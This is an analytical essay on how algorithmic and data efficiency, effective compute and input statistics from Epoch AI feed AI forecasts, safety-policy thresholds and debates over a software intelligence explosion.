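In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data has mattered far more than this. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs much better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to training data that closely matches the tasks people test, including large amounts of synthetic maths and code. But Qwen3 was also trained on more text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

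Spending on data is consistent with this view. Two companies that produce training examples, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers. This shows that developers think better data is worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much compute better data saves. Millidge admits to relying more on experience than on detailed evidence, and proposes testing the view directly by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

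Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of that test. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text.

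Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the six years, or 1.51 times a year, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24 times a year. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but the gains overlapped a great deal when measured in compute.

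The result for model recipes fits well with the other experiments. Gundlach and colleagues reversed several Transformer refinements together, compared individual training runs, and found that the refinements had improved efficiency by a factor of about 2.7. Three separate groups have now found that refinements to the Transformer give a combined gain of roughly 2 to 4 times in small models.

The result for data is less certain because it depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the simpler OpenWebText from 2019. But they may have learned a lot that multiple-choice questions don't test. The measured gains from data could be very different on coding or problem-solving benchmarks.

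Patel and Han also don't contradict the main finding of Gundlach and colleagues. Every recipe they tested used a Transformer, so their period starts after the switch to Transformers, which supplied most of the gain in the longer study. They also think compute savings understate the value of better recipes, since many changes to model design made larger training runs possible. A technique that keeps a huge run from breaking down may save no compute in a small run that would have been stable without it.

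Gains from data can also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped when compute was limited, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Large models can apparently learn something even from bad text, so filtering leaves them with less to learn from.

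This reversal probably hasn't reached the largest models yet. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimated compute of Grok 4. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, but it gives some reason to expect that the 12-fold gain from better data in small models would be smaller at the frontier.

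Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. Models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain this, because their gains grow only when compute does. Better data explains it more easily, although reinforcement learning also improved, and most counts of training compute leave out reinforcement learning.

### An experiment that could decide

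A better test would combine the two main experiments. Researchers would train an old and a new design on both old and new data, at several levels of compute, and tune the settings for each combination. They would then score every model on several kinds of text and a wide range of benchmarks. If scale dependence explains most past progress, the new design's advantage should keep growing as compute increases. If Millidge is right, the new data's advantage should be larger and persist at high compute.

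The costs below assume 40% utilisation and a price of $2.40 per H100-hour. Tuning could easily multiply them by ten.

| Compute per run | Cost per run | Cost of four runs (two designs, two datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | $17 | $67 |
| 10²² FLOP | $17,000 | $67,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.7 million | $6.7 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $17 million | $67 million |

A well-funded university group could afford the test at 10²² FLOP, a thousand times the largest budget Patel and Han used. It could also check the LSTM extrapolation. If the fitted exponents are right, an LSTM would need about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 280 times as much compute. That would cost about $4,700 at normal utilisation. LSTMs use modern chips poorly, so the real cost might be ten times higher, and tuning could add another factor of ten, bringing it to $470,000. The test would extend the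 LSTM results by more than four orders of magnitude. After speaking with Gundlach, Ho had the impression that the original experiments were so small because the group running them was short of computing power.

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the test is realistic only for a large AI company or a government with its own computing programme. Four runs would cost less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Post-training would be harder to include at any budget. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning works poorly in models that rarely succeed at a task to begin with, so small experiments may miss most of its value. The result would also depend on every earlier stage of training. The leading developers probably have some of the answers, since they test new methods and data on smaller models before a large run, but they rarely publish the results.

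## Effective compute and the forecasts that use it

Forecasters can't wait for experiments like these, so many estimate the growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in training compute by existing estimates of efficiency gains. Several well-known forecasts of very powerful AI depend on this measure, as did a leading AI company's safety policy until 2026.

### From AlexNet to AI 2027

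OpenAI researchers set out an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They compared how much compute later image models needed to match AlexNet, and found a 25-fold improvement by 2018 and a 44-fold improvement by 2019. They then multiplied the 25 by OpenAI's earlier figure of 300,000 for the growth in training compute over the same years:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

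The 7.5 million figure compares the way developers actually trained a leading model of 2018 with scaling up a 2012 model, using more parameters, data and compute and a little tuning, until it performs equally well. Nobody has tried the second approach, and the researchers called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but nobody could observe that either.

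They thought 25 was probably too low. Their method measures progress only after a model has first reached a given level of performance, so it leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible. They argued that such first-time advances could be worth a factor of 100 or more. Efficiency in machine translation had also grown much faster, by a factor of 61 in three years.

The baseline affects the result too. AlexNet's original training run went through the data 90 times, although the model had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

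Later forecasters gave effective compute a central role. Cunningham and colleagues describe Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) as an early formal model of AI takeoff. Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate 100%. In the model, automating more of the work requires more effective compute. This automation also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further.

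Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler extrapolation in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumed that compute and efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. He then used the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to project what a few more years of this growth would bring.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. In the scenario, algorithmic progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research.

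### Anthropic's testing trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its public framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2 (2025) required the company to run its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities when a model reached at least 4 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect.

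Anthropic defined the fourfold increase in effective compute by performance, not by multiplying trends. A model had reached 4 times the baseline if it did as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with 4 times its training compute. A developer can estimate this from its own models, without an estimate of yearly efficiency growth. Anthropic still called the best way to measure effective compute an open research question.

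Another part of the policy did multiply trends. Anthropic wanted stronger security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, which it defined as two years of normal progress in one year. It estimated the normal rate by multiplying yearly growth factors of 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and 3 for post-training, which gives about 35 times a year. The first two factors came from Epoch AI and the third was Anthropic's informal estimate. Two years of progress at that rate would be 35², or roughly 1,000 times.

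Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no effective-compute trigger. The company instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed.

The threshold for faster progress now refers to AI capabilities overall. Anthropic asks whether capabilities are improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It mentions effective compute only in a hypothetical example, in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year. Effective compute would then grow 9-fold a year at the normal rate of progress and 81-fold at double that rate.

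The old threshold was weak because it depended on an estimate of normal progress. If normal progress had been 9 times a year, two years of it would have been an 81-fold increase. A 1,000-fold threshold would then have represented more than three years of progress, which is too high to catch a doubling. Comparing capabilities with their own past trend avoids this problem, though Anthropic acknowledges that the new threshold has also been hard to put into practice.

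### How uncertain the product is

The range for growth in effective compute is much wider than the range for training compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year (90% interval 4 to 6) and efficiency grows by Ho's estimate of a factor of 10 a year (80% interval 2 to 50), effective compute grows by a factor of 50 a year. The table combines the two ranges in orders of magnitude, because multiplying factors means adding their orders of magnitude. It assumes that each error follows a bell curve on this scale and that the two errors are independent.

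| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× | 1.00 | 0.55 | 99% |
| Effective compute | 50× | 1.70 | 0.55 | 100% |

An 80% interval covers 1.28 standard deviations on each side, or 0.70 orders of magnitude here. Effective compute could therefore be growing by a factor of 10 to 250 a year. Learning the exact growth in training compute would barely change that range. Even with the much narrower interval from the 2024 scaling-law study, efficiency would still account for almost 90% of the variance.

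Forecasts have also come to rely more on efficiency. In log terms, efficiency made up only about a fifth of OpenAI's estimated 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, but it makes up nearly 60% of the growth when effective compute is taken to grow 50-fold a year.

If these rates continued for four years, effective compute could grow by a factor of between 10,000 and about 4 billion. Forecast dates vary less, because fast growth reaches even a distant target fairly soon. The table shows how long a 100,000-fold increase would take if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

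| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 5.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 4.3 |
| 10× | 50× | 2.9 |
| 50× | 250× | 2.1 |

By comparison, if training compute grew sixfold a year instead of fourfold, with efficiency growing tenfold, the date would come only about four months earlier.

Over longer periods, the efficiency estimate can move a forecast by many years. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, one of the best-known forecasts of when developers will build human-level AI, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress.

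Scenarios like *AI 2027* are sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth in a different way. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress and AI makes algorithmic research 10 times as fast, overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast, since the half that comes from compute doesn't change. But across the range of 2 to 50 times a year for efficiency growth, efficiency's share of progress runs from 30% to 71%, so the same tenfold speed-up would make overall progress between 3.7 and 7.4 times as fast.

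### Errors that move together

The calculation above is too simple because the errors in compute and efficiency aren't independent. Efficiency is estimated as the progress left over after accounting for training compute, so an error in training compute shifts the two factors in opposite directions.

Suppose test scores imply that effective compute grew 50-fold in a year. If training compute grew 5-fold, efficiency must have grown 10-fold. If training compute turns out to have grown only 3-fold, efficiency must have grown about 17-fold, because the 50-fold estimate is unchanged. A forecaster who corrected the compute figure but left efficiency growth at 10-fold would wrongly cut effective compute growth to 30-fold.

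This cancellation hardly narrows the range, because training compute adds so little uncertainty. Even if the two errors were perfectly opposed, the 80% interval would shrink only to about 12 to 210. Most of the uncertainty is about how much extra capability a developer gets from extra compute.

The combined benchmark score from Ho and colleagues shows how much this matters. They found that the score of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. Dividing that by k, the effect of compute on the score (0.168 on average), gives the growth in effective compute directly, without using the compute trend at all:

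growth in effective compute per year = e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 26

That is about half of 50, the product of 5 and 10. The result is 16 times a year with k from Llama 2 alone and 98 times a year with k from Llama 3.1 alone. Each family had only four models.

Some researchers estimate k from a larger and more varied set of models, which links the errors in another way. Random errors in the compute figures make the fitted line too flat, which makes k too low and the estimated growth in effective compute too high, so the errors don't cancel out.

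### When no single multiplier exists

A more basic objection is that the product may be the wrong formula. It assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

C = A × T

If efficiency gains depend on scale, no single value of A is right. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the scaling experiments as showing gains of about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over five years, the same research would multiply efficiency by about 8 for a developer training small models and about 98 for one training the largest. They regard the experiments as conclusive evidence against the simple product formula. The experiments rely on too much extrapolation to be conclusive about the size of the effect,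 but even a modest dependence on scale would make the formula wrong.

To show what could go wrong, they offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them.

| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
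| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, algorithms improve tenfold while compute stays the same. Capability rises tenfold under the simple product and not at all under the alternative. But the two formulas agree in the first and third rows, where A and T have grown together. Both grew for most of the past decade, so it's hard to tell from historical data which formula is closer to the truth. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains don't depend on scale because they didn't have enough data to test whether they do.

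Cunningham and colleagues also answer their own objection. Because developers were scaling up, they may have found methods that work best at large scale. A company that expects five times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that get more out of a small run. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for such methods and make progress, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent.

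Ho is more doubtful, arguing that methods that greatly improve models without more compute are probably hard to find, because researchers would otherwise have found them already. The reply about incentives weakens this argument, since few well-funded researchers may have been looking. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has also fallen 700-fold, which is some evidence that small runs can improve a lot. But GPT-2's level of capability is now very low, so this doesn't show whether similar gains are possible for models near the frontier, where fewer people can afford to experiment.

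Effective compute can still be useful as a rough common unit. It puts gains from buying more chips and gains from finding better methods on the same scale, and Ho defends it as an oversimplified picture that still makes clear why efficiency matters. It also does little harm in a forecast that assumes compute will keep growing as it has, because past efficiency estimates already include the gains from scaling up.

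Effective compute is least reliable as a unit when compute and research no longer grow together. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* recommends using the whole curve of performance against compute, instead of a single number, for difficult comparisons.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

Efficiency estimates matter most in the debate over a "software intelligence explosion". If AI systems become able to do all the research that improves AI, better methods would give a developer smarter AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips. Those researchers would then find the next improvements sooner. The debate is about whether this loop would keep accelerating without more chips.

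The answer depends largely on the returns to research, r. If total research effort to date doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2^r:

efficiency ∝ (total research effort)^r

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose that AI researchers' speed is proportional to efficiency. After total effort doubles, they work 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the last one.

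If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three. In theory, growth becomes infinite within two years, though physical limits would stop it well before then. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, two growth rates are enough to calculate it:

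r = log(growth in efficiency) ÷ log(growth in research effort)

They measure research effort by combining staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that help with research. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1.

If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r rises to about 2.1 and a runaway loop looks much more likely. Ho credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with noting that existing estimates of r use the conservative 3-fold figure. Ho expects the higher figure to raise r several-fold, but by this formula r only about doubles.

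Scale dependence pushes r the other way. If some of the measured growth in efficiency came from running old inventions at larger scale, researchers didn't produce that part, and a loop without more chips couldn't repeat it. In Gundlach and colleagues' fit, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown by a factor of 1.7 a year as training runs got larger. Suppose the same factor applied to efficiency as a whole. Dividing it out would reduce the growth factor of 3 to 1.8, and the growth factor of 10 to 5.9.

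Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much AI would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises by about 15 points when compute grows tenfold. If r is 1, each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. The table extends their calculation to other values of r.

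| Efficiency growth per year | Part due to larger training runs | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | None | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3× | 1.7× | 0.5 | 30% |
| 10× | None | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10× | 1.7× | 1.6 | 10% |

Their rough estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them 4 times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. The estimate is below their threshold of 15%, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. But it is above the 7% in the third row. Replacing one efficiency estimate with another reverses the conclusion, and allowing for scale dependence reverses it again.

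The 9% is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That would be only 2 to 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. However, the effect of AI on research is growing, so a low average over the past two years doesn't rule out a higher figure now.

Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made total research effort grow faster, r is lower for any given growth in efficiency.

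Scale dependence could also weaken the loop at a later step. The thresholds assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute. Under the min(A, T) formula, automated researchers could have an r well above 1 and keep finding better algorithms, but those algorithms wouldn't produce more capable models until somebody built more data centres.

Experiments need compute as well. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs but not in large ones. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might therefore struggle to tell which of their ideas work.

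Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars, while returns to human work declined much less. The agents' results came from a single run, but they suggest that buying more AI labour isn't yet enough to sustain research progress.

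Better data might offer a way around the compute bottleneck. If AI systems could build better training tasks for their successors, models might improve a lot without larger training runs, though gains from data could depend on scale too. After weighing these arguments, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still puts the chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15%.

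## What expert statements about AI progress rest on

People who disagree about the future of AI often quote the same figures for its inputs. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by over 100 experts with the support of some 30 governments, is mainly about risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a general statistical yearbook, and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) is for investors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually over decades, mostly dispute what the growth in computing power will lead to, not the growth itself.

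### Where the figures come from

| Claim | Where it appears | Qualification | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models grows about 5× a year | International AI Safety Report | "About" | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2–6× a year | International AI Safety Report | "According to a 2024 study" | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| Training datasets grow 2.5× a year | International AI Safety Report | An average | A 2022 paper by Epoch AI researchers |
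| A frontier training run costs $500 million in computing | International AI Safety Report | "Approximately" | Epoch AI |
| World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022 | Stanford HAI | A footnote warns that these are broad trends, not exact counts | Epoch AI |
| AI data centres have 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity | Stanford HAI | An estimate from chip sales | Epoch AI |
| GPU performance per dollar | Our World in Data | Theoretical top speed, purchase price only | Epoch AI and US price statistics |
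| Hyperscalers will spend about $800 billion in 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Includes some non-AI spending, omits private and foreign companies | Analysts' consensus |

Every row except the last traces back to Epoch AI or its researchers. The International AI Safety Report also cites Epoch AI for its claims that research uses most of AI companies' computing power and that training compute could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030. One of the few input figures it takes from other sources is Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, which comes from Reuters.

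Readers can easily miss that a figure comes from Epoch AI when another publisher presents it. Our World in Data, for example, combines Epoch AI's hardware data with US consumer prices, and asks people who use the chart to credit both. If a writer credits only Our World in Data, the figure seems independent of Epoch AI's data.

Epoch AI's trend pointed to $770 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026, close to the analysts' figure of $800 billion. Both numbers depend on accounts and plans that the companies published, so readers can check them against the originals.

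### Errors picked up in copying

Copying a figure from another report can spread an existing error or add a new one. Stanford HAI repeats Epoch AI's description of the 3.3× rate as growth in total capacity, although the rate comes from quarterly sales. In Stanford HAI's chart, the total rises from 0.19 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2022 to 16.54 million three years later, or about 4.4 times a year. The total grew faster than sales because the count starts from almost nothing in 2022.

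The chart ends at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, only 3% more than in the previous quarter, after a 31% rise the quarter before. The last increase is probably so small because some of the sales data hadn't come in yet. Epoch AI now puts the total for the end of 2025 at about 20 million.

The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), describes hardware costs as "dropping 30% per year". This looks like a rewording of Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improved 30% a year, but that improvement lowers the cost of a fixed amount of computing by only 23%. For costs to fall 30%, performance per dollar would have to improve 43%.

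Company accounts make this kind of mistake easier to catch. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition describes Google as "reporting more than $150 billion in annual capex in 2025", but Alphabet's accounts show about $91 billion.

The International AI Safety Report gives two projections for growth in the compute used for the largest models. Its summary projects 125-fold growth by 2030, while a later passage projects roughly 3,000-fold growth if the trend continues. These figures are close to 5³ and 5⁵, so both may assume fivefold annual growth, over three years in the first case and five in the second. The summary also describes the efficiency gain of two to six times a year as a projection, although the 2024 study measured past models.

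Epoch AI's pages can contain conflicting information when one is older than the other. Its summary of key findings lists the New Carlisle site, with 700,000 H100-equivalents, as the largest known AI data centre, while its dashboard lists Colossus 2, with 1.5 million.

### Ten citations of one measurement

If ten researchers measure something independently, their errors partly cancel out. If ten authors copy one researcher's number, they copy the error too. For n estimates that are equally uncertain, the typical error of their average is:

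error of average = error of one × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 3, averaging ten independent estimates reduces the error to a factor of about 1.4. With a correlation of 0.5, the average is still off by a factor of about 2.3, and with a correlation of 1, by the full factor of 3.

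Two figures in the same report can depend on one estimate. In Stanford HAI's report, the figures for computing capacity and power capacity both depend on Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales. The power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts is the maximum power of the chips sold, 11.8 gigawatts, multiplied by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. If the sales estimate is 20% too high, both capacity figures will be about 20% too high, and they will still appear to support each other.

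Missing data can mislead every user of a database in the same way. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but several leading developers have stopped publishing theirs, and Stanford HAI warns that the flat trend probably understates real growth in model size.

### Epoch AI's openness and independence

Relying on one organisation is less risky if others can check its work. Epoch AI lets anyone download and reuse its data, which covers more than 3,200 AI models and over 170 types of AI chip. It also publishes many of its intermediate figures, so outsiders can recalculate a growth rate with a different starting date or set of chips.

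Open data lets people find errors, but only if someone checks it. Whitfill, who was not a co-author of the 2024 efficiency study, challenged its result, and Ho discussed the criticism in Epoch AI's own newsletter. Amazon's disclosure of its Trainium2 numbers led to a correction that no one could have made by rechecking Epoch AI's spreadsheets.

Some of the best evidence comes from records that Epoch AI didn't produce. Company filings report hyperscalers' capital expenditure and Nvidia's revenue, and Meta published the chip-hours and training compute for Llama 3.1. These records support Epoch AI's estimates most directly for spending, less directly for chips, and only occasionally for the training compute of individual models. None of them measures algorithmic efficiency.

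Epoch AI is a non-profit founded in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on risks from advanced AI, has been one of its main funders. Epoch AI sells custom research and advice, and advertises on its dashboard that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have been more open about this.

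That payment had no direct bearing on the estimates of chips or compute, because FrontierMath measures capability. Still, a funder worried about AI risk and a company trying to attract investors might both like to see high growth rates. Epoch AI's revisions don't suggest a consistent slant toward higher rates. It raised its estimate for performance per dollar from 30% to 49% a year, but lowered its headline rate for new computing capacity from 3.3 to 2.5 and removed its figure for algorithmic efficiency from the dashboard. Changes of definition and period explain much of this, so the revisions are only weak evidence of neutrality.

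### An efficiency estimate without its interval

Omitting the range matters most for the efficiency estimate. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, writes that algorithms are "improving by approximately 3× per year". The 2024 study behind the commonly quoted figure of 3 gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and a later recalculation widened it to between 1.5 and 64.

The missing interval matters for policy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries could check that nobody is training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. They list algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties, since better methods let a smaller, easier-to-hide training run reach the same capability.

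Suppose an agreement bans models as capable as those that take 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The table shows what inspectors would have to look for five years later, assuming that efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate, that the gains apply equally to small and large training runs, and that the runs use H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Efficiency growth per year | Compute needed after five years | Hardware needed |
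|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP | About 170 chips for three months |
| 3× | 4.1 × 10²² FLOP | About 13 chips for three months |
| 6.3× | 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | One chip for a month |

Inspectors might find 170 chips by tracking sales and visiting data centres, but they would have little chance of finding just one. The range is narrower if efficiency gains are smaller in small runs, as the scaling experiments suggest. Still, a negotiator who saw only "3× per year" would not know that whether the agreement was feasible depended on that figure.

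### The record of forecasts

Good measurements of inputs haven't led to good forecasts of what AI can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

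| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
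| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Consensus documents went out of date just as quickly. The International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, cites a panel of experts who gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of AI's time horizon on software tasks that its author considered clearly too conservative by early March.

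Forecasters got some things right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

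A few forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

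### Inputs or what they produced

Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why so many people underestimated AI progress. The largest training run that outsiders know of is still Grok 4, from July 2025, so anyone who had extended the fivefold trend would have predicted more compute than the public record shows. Forecasts of spending have also been much more accurate than forecasts of capability. Epoch AI's projection of hyperscaler capex for the first quarter of 2026 was off by less than 1%, although it was made only one quarter ahead.

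The same growth in training compute has accompanied two very different rates of progress in capability. Epoch AI describes training compute as growing 5× a year throughout the period since 2020. It also reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

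Todd blames much of his error on this change. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A score that starts at 2% and reaches 4% after six months will be at 32% after two years if it doubles every six months, but only at 10% if it gains two percentage points every six months.

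METR had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping the researchers. The estimate covers only one company, but it draws on internal records that outsiders usually lack.

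Inputs that nobody could measure well may explain part of the underestimate. Todd's 2025 forecast relied on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power used while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. The standard compute trend mainly captures pretraining, and no public series tracked the growth in reinforcement learning or the research that AI systems had begun to do. A forecaster with perfect data on capex, chips and pretraining would probably still have underestimated progress.

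Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow, which would slow AI progress unless AI does enough of the research to compensate. Forecasts based only on compute will again be too low if AI does compensate, while forecasts that extend the recent capability trend will be too high if it doesn't.

### How much the inputs can settle

Some people conclude that well-measured inputs are too far removed from capability to settle anything about risk. The International AI Safety Report partly supports this view. After setting out the input trends, it presents four scenarios for 2030 and treats all of them as plausible, including one in which AI stalls at roughly its 2025 level and one in which it matches or exceeds people at cognitive work. Risk also depends on things that compute figures don't measure, such as how reliable the systems are, who uses them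 and what safeguards they have. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that organisations often take years to adopt a technology that already works.

This view is right that the growth rate of compute doesn't show how dangerous AI will be in 2030, but it goes too far if it treats the inputs as irrelevant. Some of the report's possible causes of slower progress involve the inputs. For example, investors could lose confidence and cut spending, which would show up in company accounts within a quarter or two. In 2026, the accounts showed spending rising instead. They are therefore evidence against a slowdown caused by spending cuts, but not against one with other causes, such as methods that stop working.

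The opposite view is that even the least certain input is known well enough to matter. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that "several times per year" reasonably describes efficiency growth, though no exact rate does. Many decisions need only a rough figure. The International AI Safety Report puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. The table shows how long the cost of matching such a model would take to fall to $5 million if hardware performance per dollar also kept improving by 49% a year.

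| Efficiency growth per year | Fall in cost per year | Years until cost falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12× | 1.7× | 9.0 |
| 2× | 3.0× | 4.2 |
| 3× | 4.5× | 3.1 |
| 10× | 14.9× | 1.7 |

If the figure is anywhere from 2× to 10×, many smaller organisations would be able to afford capabilities in less than five years that only the richest companies can afford today. A government can decide whether to prepare for that without a more precise estimate, but it needs one to decide when to have its defences ready.

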